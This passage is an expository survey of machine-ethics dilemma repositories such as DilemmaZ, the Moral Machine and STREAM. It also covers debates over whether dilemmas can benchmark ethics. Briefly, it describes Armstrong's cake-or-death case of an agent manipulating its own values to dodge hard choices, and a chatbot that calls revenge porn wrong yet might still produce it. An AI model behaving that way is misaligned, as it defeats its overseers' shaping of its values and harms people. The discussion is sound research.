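# Shared, user-extensible repositories of moral dilemmas for machine ethics research

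## Why machine ethics researchers want a common collection of dilemmas

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines whose decisions take moral considerations into account. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and it matters most when machines take over jobs in which a bad decision can hurt somebody, such as driving a car or looking after a patient. Researchers in the field have designed several dozen systems that choose or recommend the morally better action from a set of options. It is harder to say how good these systems are, because most teams have tested their own system on one or two scenarios they chose themselves. Since at least 2016, some researchers have wanted a common collection of test cases that anyone can search, use and add to, as other branches of artificial intelligence already have.

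### Two ways to build a moral machine

Such a system is usually called an artificial moral agent, which Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, define as a computational agent whose decisions or behaviour towards people and other machines have certain ethical qualities. This definition is broad. A scale by the philosopher James Moor, summarised in the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, separates four levels. The lowest level covers machines that merely affect people, such as an assembly-line robot that replaces a worker. The second covers machines such as airliner autopilots, whose designers cared a great deal about safety but put no ethics as such into the software. The third covers explicit ethical agents, the main focus of machine ethics, which use ethical knowledge or reasoning to make decisions. The highest level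 covers agents that can also justify their judgements, and so far only humans qualify.

One way to build an explicit ethical agent is to encode rules or a moral theory in a form that a computer can process and have the machine check its planned actions against it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics: do not harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. Every few seconds, a simulation module predicted how the robot's current plan would affect the people around it and the robot itself. A predicted breach of a law received a large negative score, largest for the first law, and the robot then interrupted its plan and pursued a less harmful goal.

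The alternative is to let the machine learn from examples. Someone collects moral decision problems and labels each with the judgement the machine should reach, and a learning program looks for the pattern. An early medical adviser by Anderson and colleagues worked roughly this way. According to Nallur, the program derived general rules from training cases, aiming for rules that biomedical ethicists would find acceptable, and then advised nurses. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save his life, the program recommended trying again to change his mind, on the grounds that a person who may not foresee the consequences is not deciding with full autonomy.

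*Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, describes the drawbacks of both routes. If engineers write the rules down, it is possible, at least in principle, to prove mathematically that the machine reasons as intended. But moral rules are vague, and they conflict with one another. One of the paper's examples comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving extremely painful shocks, and rescuing him now means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Does it matter how many people are watching? Asimov's laws give no guidance on how to weigh a grave harm to one person against a lesser harm to many.

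Training a machine on examples avoids the need for a finished moral theory, but it requires many varied examples labelled with the right judgements, and even moral philosophers disagree about what those are. A trained machine may also be unable to explain its choices. Whether or not they use training, builders need moral cases, either for the machine to learn from or to test the finished machine.

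### Dilemmas, benchmarks and repositories

Machine ethics researchers use "dilemma" in a strict and a loose sense. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, use the strict sense, in which the agent has to decide even though every available choice infringes some accepted ethical principle. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, also apply the word to choices that any person would find trivial. They reason that a machine has no grounds for preferring one option until somebody programs or trains it to, so the options start out morally equal for the machine.

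In work on shared collections, a dilemma is any described situation in which an agent must choose between options that differ morally, even if the answer is obvious to a human reader. The definition needs to be this loose because a builder will want to know whether a system gets the easy cases right before worrying about the hard ones.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. Dennis and colleagues point to two collections that advanced other areas of AI: ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures for image recognition, and the Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers, a library of logic problems for programs that search for proofs. Anyone with a new method can test it on the same material as everyone else and report a comparable score.

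A repository is a maintained collection that other people can search, download and add to. Researchers publish an ordinary dataset once and then mostly leave it alone. A repository collects the cases themselves, unlike a polling site such as the Moral Machine, which asks visitors which outcome they prefer when a self-driving car is about to crash. A repository becomes a benchmark only when someone decides which cases count and how to score the answers.

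### The tests that researchers actually used

Without a common collection, researchers relied on a few well-known dilemmas. Nallur found that simulating ethical dilemmas was the most popular way to evaluate a system. If the system resolved a dilemma in a particular way, its builders took this as a sign that they had implemented ethics successfully. Nallur lists four recurring dilemmas.

- The trolley problem comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, who published it in 1967. The driver of a runaway trolley can steer it onto one of two tracks, and five men are working on one of them and a single man on the other.
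- In the burning room, a robot has to decide whether to risk its own destruction to save an object that belongs to a human. It does not know how much the human values the object, and there is no time to find out.
- Cake or death gives a robot the choice between baking a cake and killing someone. Stuart Armstrong devised it to show that an agent whose values are still open to change can manipulate them to dodge hard choices, and so arrive consistently at the obviously wrong answer.
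- In the lying dilemma, a health-care robot discovers that it can get its patient to exercise by telling lies and playing on guilt. When, if ever, does the good outcome make the lie acceptable?

The burning room is about missing information, while cake or death is about how a machine acquires its values, so a system's success on one is little evidence that it can handle the other. (Whether such puzzles make good tests at all is a separate dispute.) Nallur concluded that the field had "no generally accepted test cases", and his own comparison of ten implementations supports this. It covers seven features, including whether the builders ran a user study or a simulation, how the system represents actions, and whether others can download it. By his count, three of the ten had been through a user study, five through a simulation, and four through neither. None of the seven features is how well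 the system decides, and without shared test cases it is hard to see how he could have compared the systems on that.

The systems already mentioned show why, because each was evaluated differently. Vanderelst and Winfield put their robot into staged situations and watched whether it avoided harm to humans and to itself. The builders of the medical adviser aimed for rules that ethicists would accept, and never tried the program with users in a real setting. In another project that Nallur covers, the builders of a decision system for an unmanned aircraft proved mathematically that it would choose the least unethical of its available plans. Checking four properties took four days. Each of these results may be sound, but a hospital could not compare them to find out which design would deal best with a patient who refuses treatment.

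The broadest evidence comes from Tolmeijer and colleagues at the University of Zürich. They searched eight library databases, followed up related work by hand, and selected 49 papers, published between 1994 and 2018, that describe 48 ethical machines. Each paper had to implement a system, describe one in enough detail for others to implement, or offer a language for describing ethical cases. The researchers then classified how the builders had evaluated their work. More than half had done no evaluation or only an informal one, which usually meant walking through a few example scenarios or remarking that the results looked reasonable. The rest used tests or formal proofs, in about equal numbers.

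Even that better half is less comparable than it looks. A proof shows only that a machine meets its specification, so somebody must already have written the right one. Among the builders who ran tests, some compared the machine's output with the opinions of lay people, some with those of experts, and some with the law. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that the papers rarely included source code, so outsiders could not easily run a system on their own cases. They also describe the field as separate clusters that confirm their own assumptions and have little to do with each other.

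As a remedy, they proposed benchmarks for particular domains, with typical cases and answers that experts in the domain agree on, and they considered this work no less important than building the machines. Such benchmarks would be narrower than one general collection of dilemmas, and more useful to a hospital than to a philosopher.

### The call from Dagstuhl

The idea of a general collection goes back at least to a seminar held from 29 May to 3 June 2016 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Twenty-six people from robotics, philosophy, law, political science and neighbouring fields attended. The organisers' summary, *Engineering Moral Agents* (2016), suggests in a single sentence that a comprehensive database of moral dilemmas from the literature would help computer scientists and moral philosophers work together. Researchers could use the examples as benchmarks when they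 formalise or implement moral reasoning.

The seminar's organisers originally wanted a compilation of published examples, and in that passage they did not discuss outside contributions, scoring, or maintenance. Bjørgen and colleagues introduced the idea of a collection that users can extend. They cited the seminar's report for the need and put a prototype called DilemmaZ online.

Marija Slavkovik, who coordinated the seminar, and Louise Dennis, who took part in it, both later guided the University of Bergen student project that produced the prototype. Nallur in Dublin and the Zürich surveyors reached much the same diagnosis from their own reading of the literature, which suggests that the concern is not confined to one small group, though the remedies they proposed were somewhat different. The seminar's organisers also admitted that hardly anyone from machine learning had attended. This is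 unfortunate, because people who train machines on examples seem to have the most obvious use for a large collection of dilemmas.

*A Use Case Library for Machine Ethics* (2026), a project description from the University of Manchester, makes much the same complaint as was made ten years earlier, that most systems have been applied to only one or two simple problems. These include whether it is ethical to give a girl flowers, a choice between cake and killing, and collisions of autonomous cars, and in many of them the correct answer is unclear. The document proposes a new database with a standard template for entries. It also says that the collection by Bjørgen and colleagues, which it calls largely unstructured, is no longer readily available.

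Dennis and colleagues likewise find no agreed standards for evaluating ethical reasoning, and describe machine ethics as a field of toy examples. As far as they know, none of the benchmark sets they review from machine ethics proper is in use outside the team that made it, and that includes one Dennis and Slavkovik helped to make. Researchers who study language models have produced many moral benchmarks, but mostly in a separate literature and with text-only questions that would be of little use to, for example, a robot working from sensor data.

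### What sharing is supposed to bring

Bjørgen and colleagues give the fullest account of a repository's benefits. The main one is that engineers and regulators could compare systems built on different moral theories, and for different jobs, by testing them on the same dilemmas. Bjørgen and colleagues think this could work, up to a point, even when a manufacturer keeps its software secret, because testers can infer something about a system's values from its choices.

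Researchers also expect a repository to serve as a record. Papers on machine ethics are scattered over several disciplines, so developers cannot easily find out which examples others have used, in what settings and in what formal notation. Newcomers could start from one organised collection instead of searching journals in philosophy, robotics and logic. Someone who has already translated a dilemma into logic or numbers could deposit the translation next to the plain-English text for others to adapt, and the community might reach a standard format sooner.

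These benefits are plausible, but in 2018 they were predictions, which Bjørgen and colleagues based on the lack of such a collection rather than on experience with one. Some of the benefits also need a much more carefully built collection than others. A student can learn a lot from disorganized cases in plain English, as long as the website stays online. To compare two systems, researchers need cases that both systems can process and that don't change between tests, and someone has to decide what counts as a good answer. That decision is harder for moral dilemmas than it was for ImageNet, whose makers could rely on people usually agreeing about what a chair looks like.

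## Which scenarios can test a machine's ethics

The trolley problem is the usual test case for machine ethics, but critics doubt that it reveals much about a machine. A more radical objection is that the problem has no right answer, so a machine can neither pass nor fail it.

### Three classes of dilemma

Bjørgen and colleagues, who built the DilemmaZ prototype, sort dilemmas into three classes, mostly by who struggles with them.

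Moral philosophy dilemmas are choices on which ethical theories disagree, and philosophers typically use them to expose a theory's weaknesses. For example, act-utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, easily settles the trolley problem, since one death is better than five. But the same reasoning is much harder to accept when a surgeon could save five patients who need transplants by killing a healthy person for her organs.

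Common-sense dilemmas are easy for people but not for machines. Bjørgen and colleagues give the example of cake or death, in a simpler version than its inventor's, where the only question is whether the robot bakes the cake. People bring considered judgements to such a choice, but a robot starts out with none. Considered judgements are moral verdicts that hold up across ethical theories, such as that murder is wrong except in exceptional circumstances.

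Machine ethics dilemmas arise mainly when the decision-maker is an artificial agent. Terrorists have several times hijacked lorries and driven them into crowds. Engineers could prevent such attacks with a driving system that takes control from the driver when the lorry is about to run people over. But then a gang could stop any lorry by standing in front of it, and overpower the driver. The system therefore has to work out when to take control. A human driver who sees strangers blocking the road has a similar problem, but the system's problem may differ because the same software would run in every lorry, and hijackers could learn how it behaves.

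A scenario can move between classes. Bjørgen and colleagues describe an earlier project in which two robots caring for intensive care patients must neither withhold pain medication nor sacrifice a patient for organs. They count both requirements as common-sense dilemmas, although the second is the surgeon dilemma. This seems right, because the surgeon's choice is difficult for someone defending act-utilitarianism but not for a hospital.

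Bjørgen and colleagues prefer common-sense and machine ethics dilemmas as tests. Philosophy dilemmas help people compare ethical theories, which nobody expects a machine to do. Its developers choose a theory before they deploy it, or it learns to tell good options from bad ones in some other way, such as training. A common-sense dilemma has an answer that hardly depends on context, so it can check whether a machine can make basic moral distinctions. Machine ethics dilemmas have no ready answer, but a machine's choice and the facts it considers give some indication of the values or theory behind that choice.

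They argue earlier that philosophy dilemmas are less interesting as tests, but in their conclusion they list both philosophy dilemmas and machine ethics dilemmas as ways to demonstrate a system's advanced abilities. They do not say what an advanced answer to the trolley problem would look like.

### The argument that dilemmas have no right answer

The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that researchers who test machines with dilemmas make a category mistake by treating dilemmas as a kind of thing they are not.

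1. To score a machine, a benchmark needs a correct answer to compare the machine's answer with.
2. Philosophers use dilemmas to draw out intuitions and explain them, and not to establish which action is right.
3. A dilemma therefore comes without a correct answer.
4. Researchers who want to score a machine on one have to take the answer from somewhere else, typically a survey.
5. A survey establishes what the respondents say they prefer, which is a fact about the respondents.
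6. So the score measures how closely the machine agrees with the respondents, and not how ethical it is.

The need for a correct answer is clearest in image recognition. A program that labels a photograph of a horse as a zebra is wrong, whatever anybody prefers. *A Category Mistake* (2022), LaCroix's shorter version of the argument for the American Philosophical Association's blog, mentions a finding that nearly 6% of ImageNet's labels are incorrect, which can only be true if those images have correct labels.

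Philosophers compare the trolley problem with variants that differ in one element to find out whether that element matters. In the best-known variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a footbridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push, although one person dies and five survive either way. Foot explained such differences by arguing that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them. Her real subject was abortion, and trolleys were useful because readers had few prior feelings about them. According to LaCroix, philosophers can draw only a conditional conclusion: if your intuitions are roughly like these, this is what explains them, so someone with different intuitions has neither made a mistake nor refuted Foot.

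LaCroix's main example of a survey that stands in for the right answer is the Moral Machine. Its makers originally wanted only to describe people's preferences, but some of them later proposed automating decisions by aggregating those preferences. Researchers want to know the right decision in a crash, but the data show only what most visitors to a website said they preferred, and those visitors are unlikely to be a representative sample. LaCroix worries that once people forget this difference, a carmaker could call its car ethical for doing well on a set of trolley problems that measured only agreement with a poll.

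He anticipates the reply that there are no moral facts, so public opinion is the closest thing to a standard. He accepts that the survey is the right tool on this view, but complains that researchers often present the result as a measure of ethics itself. He also accepts some uses of dilemmas, because he thinks researchers may measure a proxy in place of their real target if the proxy represents the target well and they know what they are measuring.

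The way philosophers use dilemmas does not clearly show that dilemmas have no right answers. Philosophers cite the surgeon dilemma as evidence against act-utilitarianism, and it can be evidence only if killing the healthy person is wrong. LaCroix could reply as he does to Edmund Gettier's cases, the standard counterexamples to the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. He concludes that we learn more about philosophers than about knowledge from the success of those cases, and he could say the same about the surgeon dilemma. But then no example could count against a moral theory, which is a serious drawback of using this reply to keep trolley problems out of robotics.

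In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni defend the stronger claim that ethics cannot be benchmarked at all. One of their reasons is that a benchmark presupposes moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false independently of what anyone thinks. Philosophers disagree about moral realism. Emotivists, for instance, hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and so cannot be true or false. The other reason is that rare situations, which engineers call the long tail, are practically endless, so no dataset can include them all. This is a more serious problem for a self-driving car, which might kill someone in an unfamiliar situation, than for a chess program, which would at worst lose the game.

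I don't think that either reason establishes impossibility.

LaCroix and Luccioni explicitly take no side on whether moral realism is true, so their argument shows at most that researchers are not entitled to assume it. The long tail of possible scenarios means that no finite test can certify a machine as ethical. Such a test can still reveal faults, just as a driving test can show that a candidate runs red lights without covering every road.

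LaCroix and Luccioni also consider a counterexample to the claim that a moral benchmark needs moral facts. Engineers can score an image program on recognising unicorns, although unicorns do not exist. They reply that pictures of unicorns do exist, and that people largely agree about what counts as one. They grant that a benchmark for social conventions might be possible. They would rather researchers spoke of "values" than "ethics", because that makes it harder to avoid saying whose values a machine has.

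### How much of the objection applies to each class

LaCroix's objection is most convincing for philosophy dilemmas. Where people disagree about the answer, a tester who rewards the majority view is measuring conformity. These dilemmas still have two uses. Developers who have built a machine around a moral theory can check whether it gives the answer the theory requires. An act-utilitarian machine that refuses to divert the trolley has a fault, whether or not act-utilitarianism is true. Researchers can also use dilemmas much as philosophers do, by presenting a machine with a dilemma and several variants, without scoring it, to find out which differences affect its choice.

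Cake or death is much less vulnerable to LaCroix and Luccioni's objection, because people do not disagree about it. LaCroix and Luccioni could say that this agreement is only a convention, but an engineer can accept that, since nobody would buy a robot that kills its owner when asked for a cake, whatever the nature of moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni cite Bjørgen and colleagues among those who recommend trolley-style tests, but Bjørgen and colleagues rate such dilemmas below common-sense ones, where the objection is weakest.

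Easy cases can also catch real faults. Nallur points out that the robot programmed with Asimov's laws depends on carefully chosen numbers for good and bad outcomes, and that a small typing error could reverse its priorities while the program still ran. Developers who reran a few dozen obvious cases after every change would probably notice such an error. They would learn much less from a pass than from a failure, because a machine can choose cake over killing and still be dangerous in many other ways.

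The lorry problem comes from engineering, so engineers who use it cannot be accused of misusing a philosophical thought experiment. It still lacks an agreed answer, partly because the answer depends on how common attacks and hijackings are. Bjørgen and colleagues mainly want to infer a machine's values from its behaviour, which does not require a correct answer. But the inference is unreliable. If a system never takes control, its designers may have wanted to respect the driver's authority, feared hijackers, or never thought about the problem. Testers would need many variants of the case to tell these explanations apart.

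Nallur defends the use of dilemmas in general on practical grounds. He concedes that the four usual dilemmas may illustrate only a particular kind of problem and may reflect the biases of the technologists who use them, so he proposes adding dilemmas from more domains. He finds it harder to answer the objection that dilemmas are unsuitable in principle, but he replies that engineers need some objective way to evaluate their work and will keep using dilemmas as long as nobody proposes an alternative.

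This prediction was right, and language model researchers have since built several benchmarks out of dilemmas. It is still a weak justification, because a bad measuring instrument does not become accurate when it is the only one available. Nallur also writes that only careful experiments can reassure people that a robot has moral principles, so there is an alternative of sorts, though it takes many resources. A better reply to LaCroix would be to score machines only on cases whose answers hardly anyone disputes, and to use the other cases to describe machines without grading them.

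### Judging, assessing and choosing

Even an undisputed answer is of little use if testers do not know which ability they are testing. Dennis and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest problem with existing benchmarks. To make a decision, a machine has to identify its options, evaluate each of them, compare them and pick one. Dennis and colleagues propose that testers distinguish three moral abilities within this process:

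- judging, which is working out the moral qualities of an option
- assessing, which is comparing options by their moral qualities
- choosing, which is picking the option that is most ethical by some standard.

They are not entirely strict about the boundary, and at one point allow that judging may include comparison. But one of their examples makes the difference between judging and choosing clear. A user asks a chatbot to turn a photo of his ex-partner into pornography. The chatbot makes a moral judgement when it retrieves the information that creating revenge porn is wrong, and a moral decision when it refuses the request, although it could have produced the image.

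A chatbot could say that revenge porn is wrong and still produce it on request, and testers who only asked for its judgement would never find out. According to Dennis and colleagues, benchmarks for language models have mostly examined judgement. Some machines rely on a separate mechanism that removes morally wrong options before the machine acts. Such a machine might behave well but be unable to answer questions about right and wrong, so a questionnaire would underrate it.

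Testers also have to decide whether correct answers are enough. Dennis and colleagues think a machine should be able to give reasons for its choices, partly because a person who disagrees with a choice may still recognise that the machine made it competently. The same chatbot may also respond differently to the same prompt, so a tester who asks once could record a good answer that the chatbot gives only half the time.

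### Machines that act and machines that advise

Whether an answer is good can also depend on who will act on it. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with a case from Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to stay alive. He knows that Carla keeps insulin in her house, but he does not have permission to enter. The dilemma is whether he is justified in breaking in and taking it.

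The case is hard because it sets Hal's life against Carla's property. Carla is also diabetic, so she may need the insulin herself. The machine only advises Hal, who then decides whether to break in. Dennis and colleagues call this decision-aiding, as opposed to decision-making, in which the machine carries out the action itself.

If Hal sent a household robot to fetch the insulin, whether the robot should break in would be a separate question. Dennis and colleagues note that an act may be right for a person and wrong for a machine in the same situation. Many people who would forgive a desperate man for breaking a window might not want robots on the market that break into houses whenever they calculate that a life is at stake. A benchmark that records only "break in" or "stay out" would not show whether the answer applies to a person or a robot.

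The consequences of a mistake differ too. The early medical adviser that Nallur describes gave its recommendation to a nurse, who was free to ignore it, whereas the Asimov robot interrupted its own plans and acted. Some systems fall between these extremes and require a person to approve each action. Their designers tend to assume that this person will also think about the ethics, but someone who is busy or has come to trust the machine may not.

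Some test questions ask only for a judgement of someone's action, not for a decision or advice. Psychologists use such questions to study the grounds on which people condemn an action. For example, they describe a boy throwing rocks at cows in a pasture and ask whether he is doing something wrong. Researchers have put many questions of this kind into benchmarks for language models. The questions are more relevant now that people ask chatbots for advice, which developers did not originally design them to give. Still, asking whether the boy is doing something wrong does not test what a chatbot would advise someone to do about him.

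### Basic moral competence

Dennis and colleagues think that machine ethics has concentrated too uncritically on hard dilemmas like Hal's. They suggest this is because the field is close to moral philosophy and because dilemmas are engaging to argue about. People thinking of deploying a machine usually ask a more modest question, whether it has basic moral competence. Will a self-driving car drive safely, or as fast as it can get away with? Will a medical system put the patient first when its designers have sponsorship deals with drug companies? Will a household robot interrupt its task to stop a child from falling down the stairs?

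Bjørgen and colleagues would call these common-sense dilemmas, but they are better tests than cake or death, where the robot has no particular reason to kill anyone. The car and the medical system each have a goal that conflicts with the right action, and competent machines are likely to go wrong in practice because of such conflicts. Dennis and colleagues complain that machine ethics researchers rarely discuss this trade-off between doing a job efficiently and behaving morally. Testers could use such cases to measure the trade-off, for example by increasing the time the car could save by driving dangerously.

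The household robot also has to notice the child. Written dilemmas usually don't test this, because the author has already picked out the options and the relevant facts. A system might reliably answer that a falling child matters more than the vacuuming, and then vacuum past the stairs because it didn't recognize a moral problem in its sensor data. Testing for this failure requires a simulation or a physical trial.

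### What a repository should admit

These arguments give moderators little reason to ban any of the three classes of dilemma. Students and philosophers will want the trolley problem, and developers can use it to check a machine against a stated theory. But moderators do have reason to ask contributors to state each dilemma's class and who would act in it. DilemmaZ stored each dilemma under nine headings, including its title, text and possible actions, but had no heading for either of these details.

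Dennis and colleagues recommend that anyone crowdsourcing dilemmas encourage contributors to name the kind of machine involved, such as a vehicle, an assistance robot or a piece of software, and to consider what information it would realistically have when it starts to decide. The lorry's system, for example, can detect people in the road but probably cannot tell whether they are hijackers, so writing "a gang of hijackers blocks the road" removes most of the difficulty.

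It follows from the rest of their argument that each entry, meaning a dilemma as the repository stores it, should also state whether the machine acts or advises, and whether the test is of judging, assessing or choosing. To meet LaCroix's objection, contributors would have to add whether they are proposing the case for scoring or only for describing a machine's values. If it is for scoring, they should say where the correct answer comes from: near-universal agreement, a law, a professional code, or a particular moral theory. Moderators could then refuse to score the trolley problem by majority vote and still keep it in the collection. (How to store answers when people disagree, and how to catch badly written cases, are separate problems.)

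A strict moderator would reject the case of the boy and the cows because nobody in it has to make a choice. The contributor could fix it by adding a farm robot that sees the boy and has to decide whether to alert the farmer, warn the boy or carry on working. Moderators may also have to request everyday cases, such as a robot that ought to stop vacuuming, since contributors are more likely to submit another runaway trolley. The case of Hal and Carla would be accepted as one for a machine that gives advice, with no scored answer. A version that sends a robot to Carla's house would need a second entry, which would have to say whether the robot knows how much insulin she has left.

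## How dilemmas get into a shared collection

Builders of shared collections have tried four ways of getting dilemmas. DilemmaZ had an open form on a website. The Moral Machine has an editor where visitors build dilemmas from a fixed set of parts. STREAM, a Chinese platform, accepts submissions, which need approval before they are added. Other researchers copy texts that people wrote for their own reasons, mostly on Reddit. The first three methods rely on volunteers, but most of the dilemmas that researchers went on to use seem to have come from the projects' own staff and software, or from strangers who did not know they were contributing.

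### An open form: DilemmaZ

Seven master's students at the University of Bergen built DilemmaZ as a search engine with a web interface. The interface listed the dilemmas and let visitors search them, add new ones or export the collection.

The students stored the dilemmas in Elasticsearch, a program that keeps documents and indexes their text. Elasticsearch accepts documents with any structure, so the students could keep changing the format of an entry while they worked out what it should contain. With a conventional database, they would have had to define the columns of a table before anyone could enter data. The drawback is that Elasticsearch will store an entry with most of its headings blank unless the web form prevents it.

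A search covered all the headings of every entry, so a visitor could find a dilemma by its author, a word in the story or one of the possible actions. Bjørgen and colleagues also switched on approximate matching, which finds words spelled slightly differently from the query, such as "trolley" when a visitor types "trolly". Because the program compares letters and not meanings, a contributor who searched for "tram" could easily conclude that nobody had entered the trolley case yet.

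The export function had a small interface through which other programs could request a single dilemma or the whole repository as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data that most programming languages can read. Researchers could load the dilemmas into their own software without copying them by hand, and anyone worried about the website's future could save a copy of the whole collection. The site's code was also public on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so anyone could copy it with its full history, develop it further and offer the changes back to the project.

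Outsiders could add dilemmas through a form. The software did not check for duplicates, so the collection needed a moderator. The students had considered adding user accounts but had not done so.

It is less clear whether outsiders ever contributed to DilemmaZ. Bjørgen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the students found the first dilemmas by searching the literature by hand and loaded them with scripts rather than through the form. Dennis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the small set of examples came from a crowd-sourcing process. Dennis and Slavkovik worked on both papers, so an outsider's misunderstanding cannot explain the difference. Perhaps visitors added dilemmas after the students had finished their paper, or perhaps "crowd-sourcing" loosely describes several students searching separately. The 2018 account is more specific and was written closer to the events, but it covers only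 the initial contents. If hardly anyone else contributed, DilemmaZ shows that students can build such a form during a course, but not whether strangers would use it.

Bjørgen and colleagues warned that the site could work only as long as users both added and retrieved dilemmas, and that the community of machine ethics researchers was relatively small. They concluded that the site's survival depended heavily on how they promoted it, and that newcomers should understand it at first sight. They did not say who would promote or moderate it after the course ended.

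The University of Liverpool's data catalogue has an entry for the collection, deposited on 4 January 2018. Bjorgen, Madsen and colleagues (*DilemmaZ*, 2017) explain in the entry's description that they made the page for a course at Bergen, that the collection is incomplete, and that they wanted others to be able to add to it. The entry carries a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and republish the material if they give credit. It also has a DOI, an identifier that should keep working if the catalogue moves.

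The collection is no longer readily available, and *A Use Case Library for Machine Ethics* gives no reason. A catalogue entry can remain after a website is gone, but it has no page for searching the dilemmas and no form for submitting new ones, so a collection that exists only as a deposit is an ordinary dataset again.

The planned Manchester successor to DilemmaZ would start with a representative sample of problems from the literature. An extension would be to run existing machine ethics systems on those problems. The milestones include nothing about outside contributors, so the builders would at first gather the problems from papers themselves, much as DilemmaZ's builders did.

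### An editor with fixed parts: the Moral Machine

*Inside the Moral Machine*, an account by the Moral Machine's makers, describes how they modelled the survey on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. One of the developers, Sohan Dsouza, told Digital Trends that provoking public debate was a primary goal. By 2017, the survey had collected 30 million decisions from over 3 million visitors, according to Awad's master's thesis, *Moral machines*. The figure usually cited today, including in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, is 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

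The results published in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) come from the site's Judge mode, which uses scenarios generated by a program rather than dilemmas written by users. In these scenarios, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must either stay on course or swerve, with deaths either way. The program chooses from twenty characters, including a pregnant woman, a criminal, a male doctor and a cat. It builds most scenarios around one of six contrasts: people and pets, higher and lower social status, women and men, young and old, fit and unfit, or more lives and fewer.

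To contrast women with men, for example, the program draws one to five pairs from a set of seven female characters and their male counterparts, sometimes drawing the same pair more than once. It puts the women on one side and the men on the other. This gives 791 different line-ups, and the six contrasts together give 1,421,927.

The program then varies three more things: which group dies if the car stays on course (two options), the arrangement of passengers and pedestrians (three), and the crossing signals (three). Multiplying the number of line-ups by these 18 combinations gives about 25.6 million distinct scenarios. Each session of thirteen scenarios contains two from every contrast and one that is completely random.

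Visitors to the Moral Machine site create their own scenarios in Design mode, a separate part of the site that MIT Media Lab's *Moral Machine* page presents as an extra for people who are "feeling creative". According to the site's instructions, they first choose whether the dilemma is between two groups of pedestrians or between pedestrians and passengers. They can add a pedestrian signal, so that one group is crossing illegally, and then they place characters in each position. Everyone who is hit dies by default, but the designer can change any character's fate to an injury or an uncertain outcome, options that Judge mode never uses. The designer then titles and submits the scenario, and the site adds it to a database of user-made scenarios. The instructions don't include an approval step.

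Browse mode shows these scenarios in chronological or random order, with buttons to like and share each one and a discussion thread below it. Digital Trends reported that users could design dilemmas for others to answer, but the instructions for Browse describe only viewing, liking, sharing and discussing. Likes could identify popular scenarios, but scenarios that amuse people are not necessarily good tests of a machine.

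No one appears to have published a count of the user-made scenarios or a study that used them. Awad and colleagues left the Design and Browse data out of their main article. One likely reason is that they estimated the effect of each attribute, such as age or sex, by varying the attributes independently and at random, while people who design a scenario choose the combination deliberately. If a user puts a criminal who is crossing illegally on one side and a baby on the other, researchers cannot tell from the answers whether people responded to the criminal, the illegal crossing or the baby.

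Later researchers have reused other parts of the project. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate human answers, includes data from Classic mode, where 19,720 volunteers answered questions about three traditional trolley problems. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) followed the published procedure to generate 50,000 new scenarios without needing a stored collection. The new scenarios had longer descriptions because the models accepted only text.

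An editor with fixed parts gives every submission the same format, so a program can read them without translation. Contributors describe very little themselves, which leaves them few chances to describe a dilemma badly. They can also make careful variants by building the same scenario twice with one character changed. But although the Moral Machine can produce millions of scenarios, all of them are about whom a car should hit. Its editor offers no way to enter cake or death, Hal's need for insulin, or the household robot that has to notice a child near the stairs.

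### Submission with approval: STREAM

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *STREAM*, argued that existing moral datasets were static, while moral judgements change over time. Their platform, built at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is meant to keep growing. It stores each case as a situation and an action. In one case, a courier making a delivery notices an electric bicycle on fire at the roadside. The action is to fight the fire with an extinguisher and wait for the firefighters, which makes his delivery very late. Volunteers and language models then judge whether the action is moral.

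Language models also write many of the cases. The team gives a model moral values and norms, and the model invents situations with actions that comply with or violate them. Staff screen the results by hand before uploading them. This produces cases quickly, and each case has an intended answer because the model wrote it to respect or break a norm. It probably works better for common-sense dilemmas than for real conflicts. A model asked to illustrate honesty need not include a second norm that conflicts with it, whereas the courier's case is interesting because he cannot both put out the fire and deliver on time.

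Ethics experts wrote another part of the collection. They included the trolley problem and the dilemma of Heinz, who breaks into a house to steal medicine that his critically ill wife needs and he cannot afford. They also wrote about running a red light, giving up a seat, making noise in public and breaking an agreement with a friend. Wang and colleagues wanted both hard and easy questions because a machine should get both right.

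Members of the public can also submit situation–action pairs, which enter the database after approval. Wang and colleagues do not say who approves submissions, what the criteria are, or how many pairs users had submitted. They say that a large portion of the cases came from language models and manual review, but do not give the proportions written by machines, experts and users. Readers therefore cannot tell whether approval was strict or whether there were few submissions to approve.

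STREAM ranks its users by the number of judgements they make, but Wang and colleagues describe no comparable reward for writing a good scenario. When they published, 51 people had made 12,498 judgements, an average of 245 each. Such a high average suggests a recruited panel more than a public that might send in dilemmas unprompted. The team planned to add scenarios and participants, but it is unclear whether it has done so since 2023.

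Each pair in STREAM contains only one action, so it differs slightly from a choice between actions. To test whether a delivery robot would choose correctly, a builder would need at least one more pair, in which the courier rides past the fire. The platform's form could ask contributors for both pairs with little extra effort.

### Harvesting: Reddit posts and old novels

Researchers build a harvested collection without taking submissions. They find a place where people already describe their moral problems, copy the descriptions and filter out the unsuitable ones.

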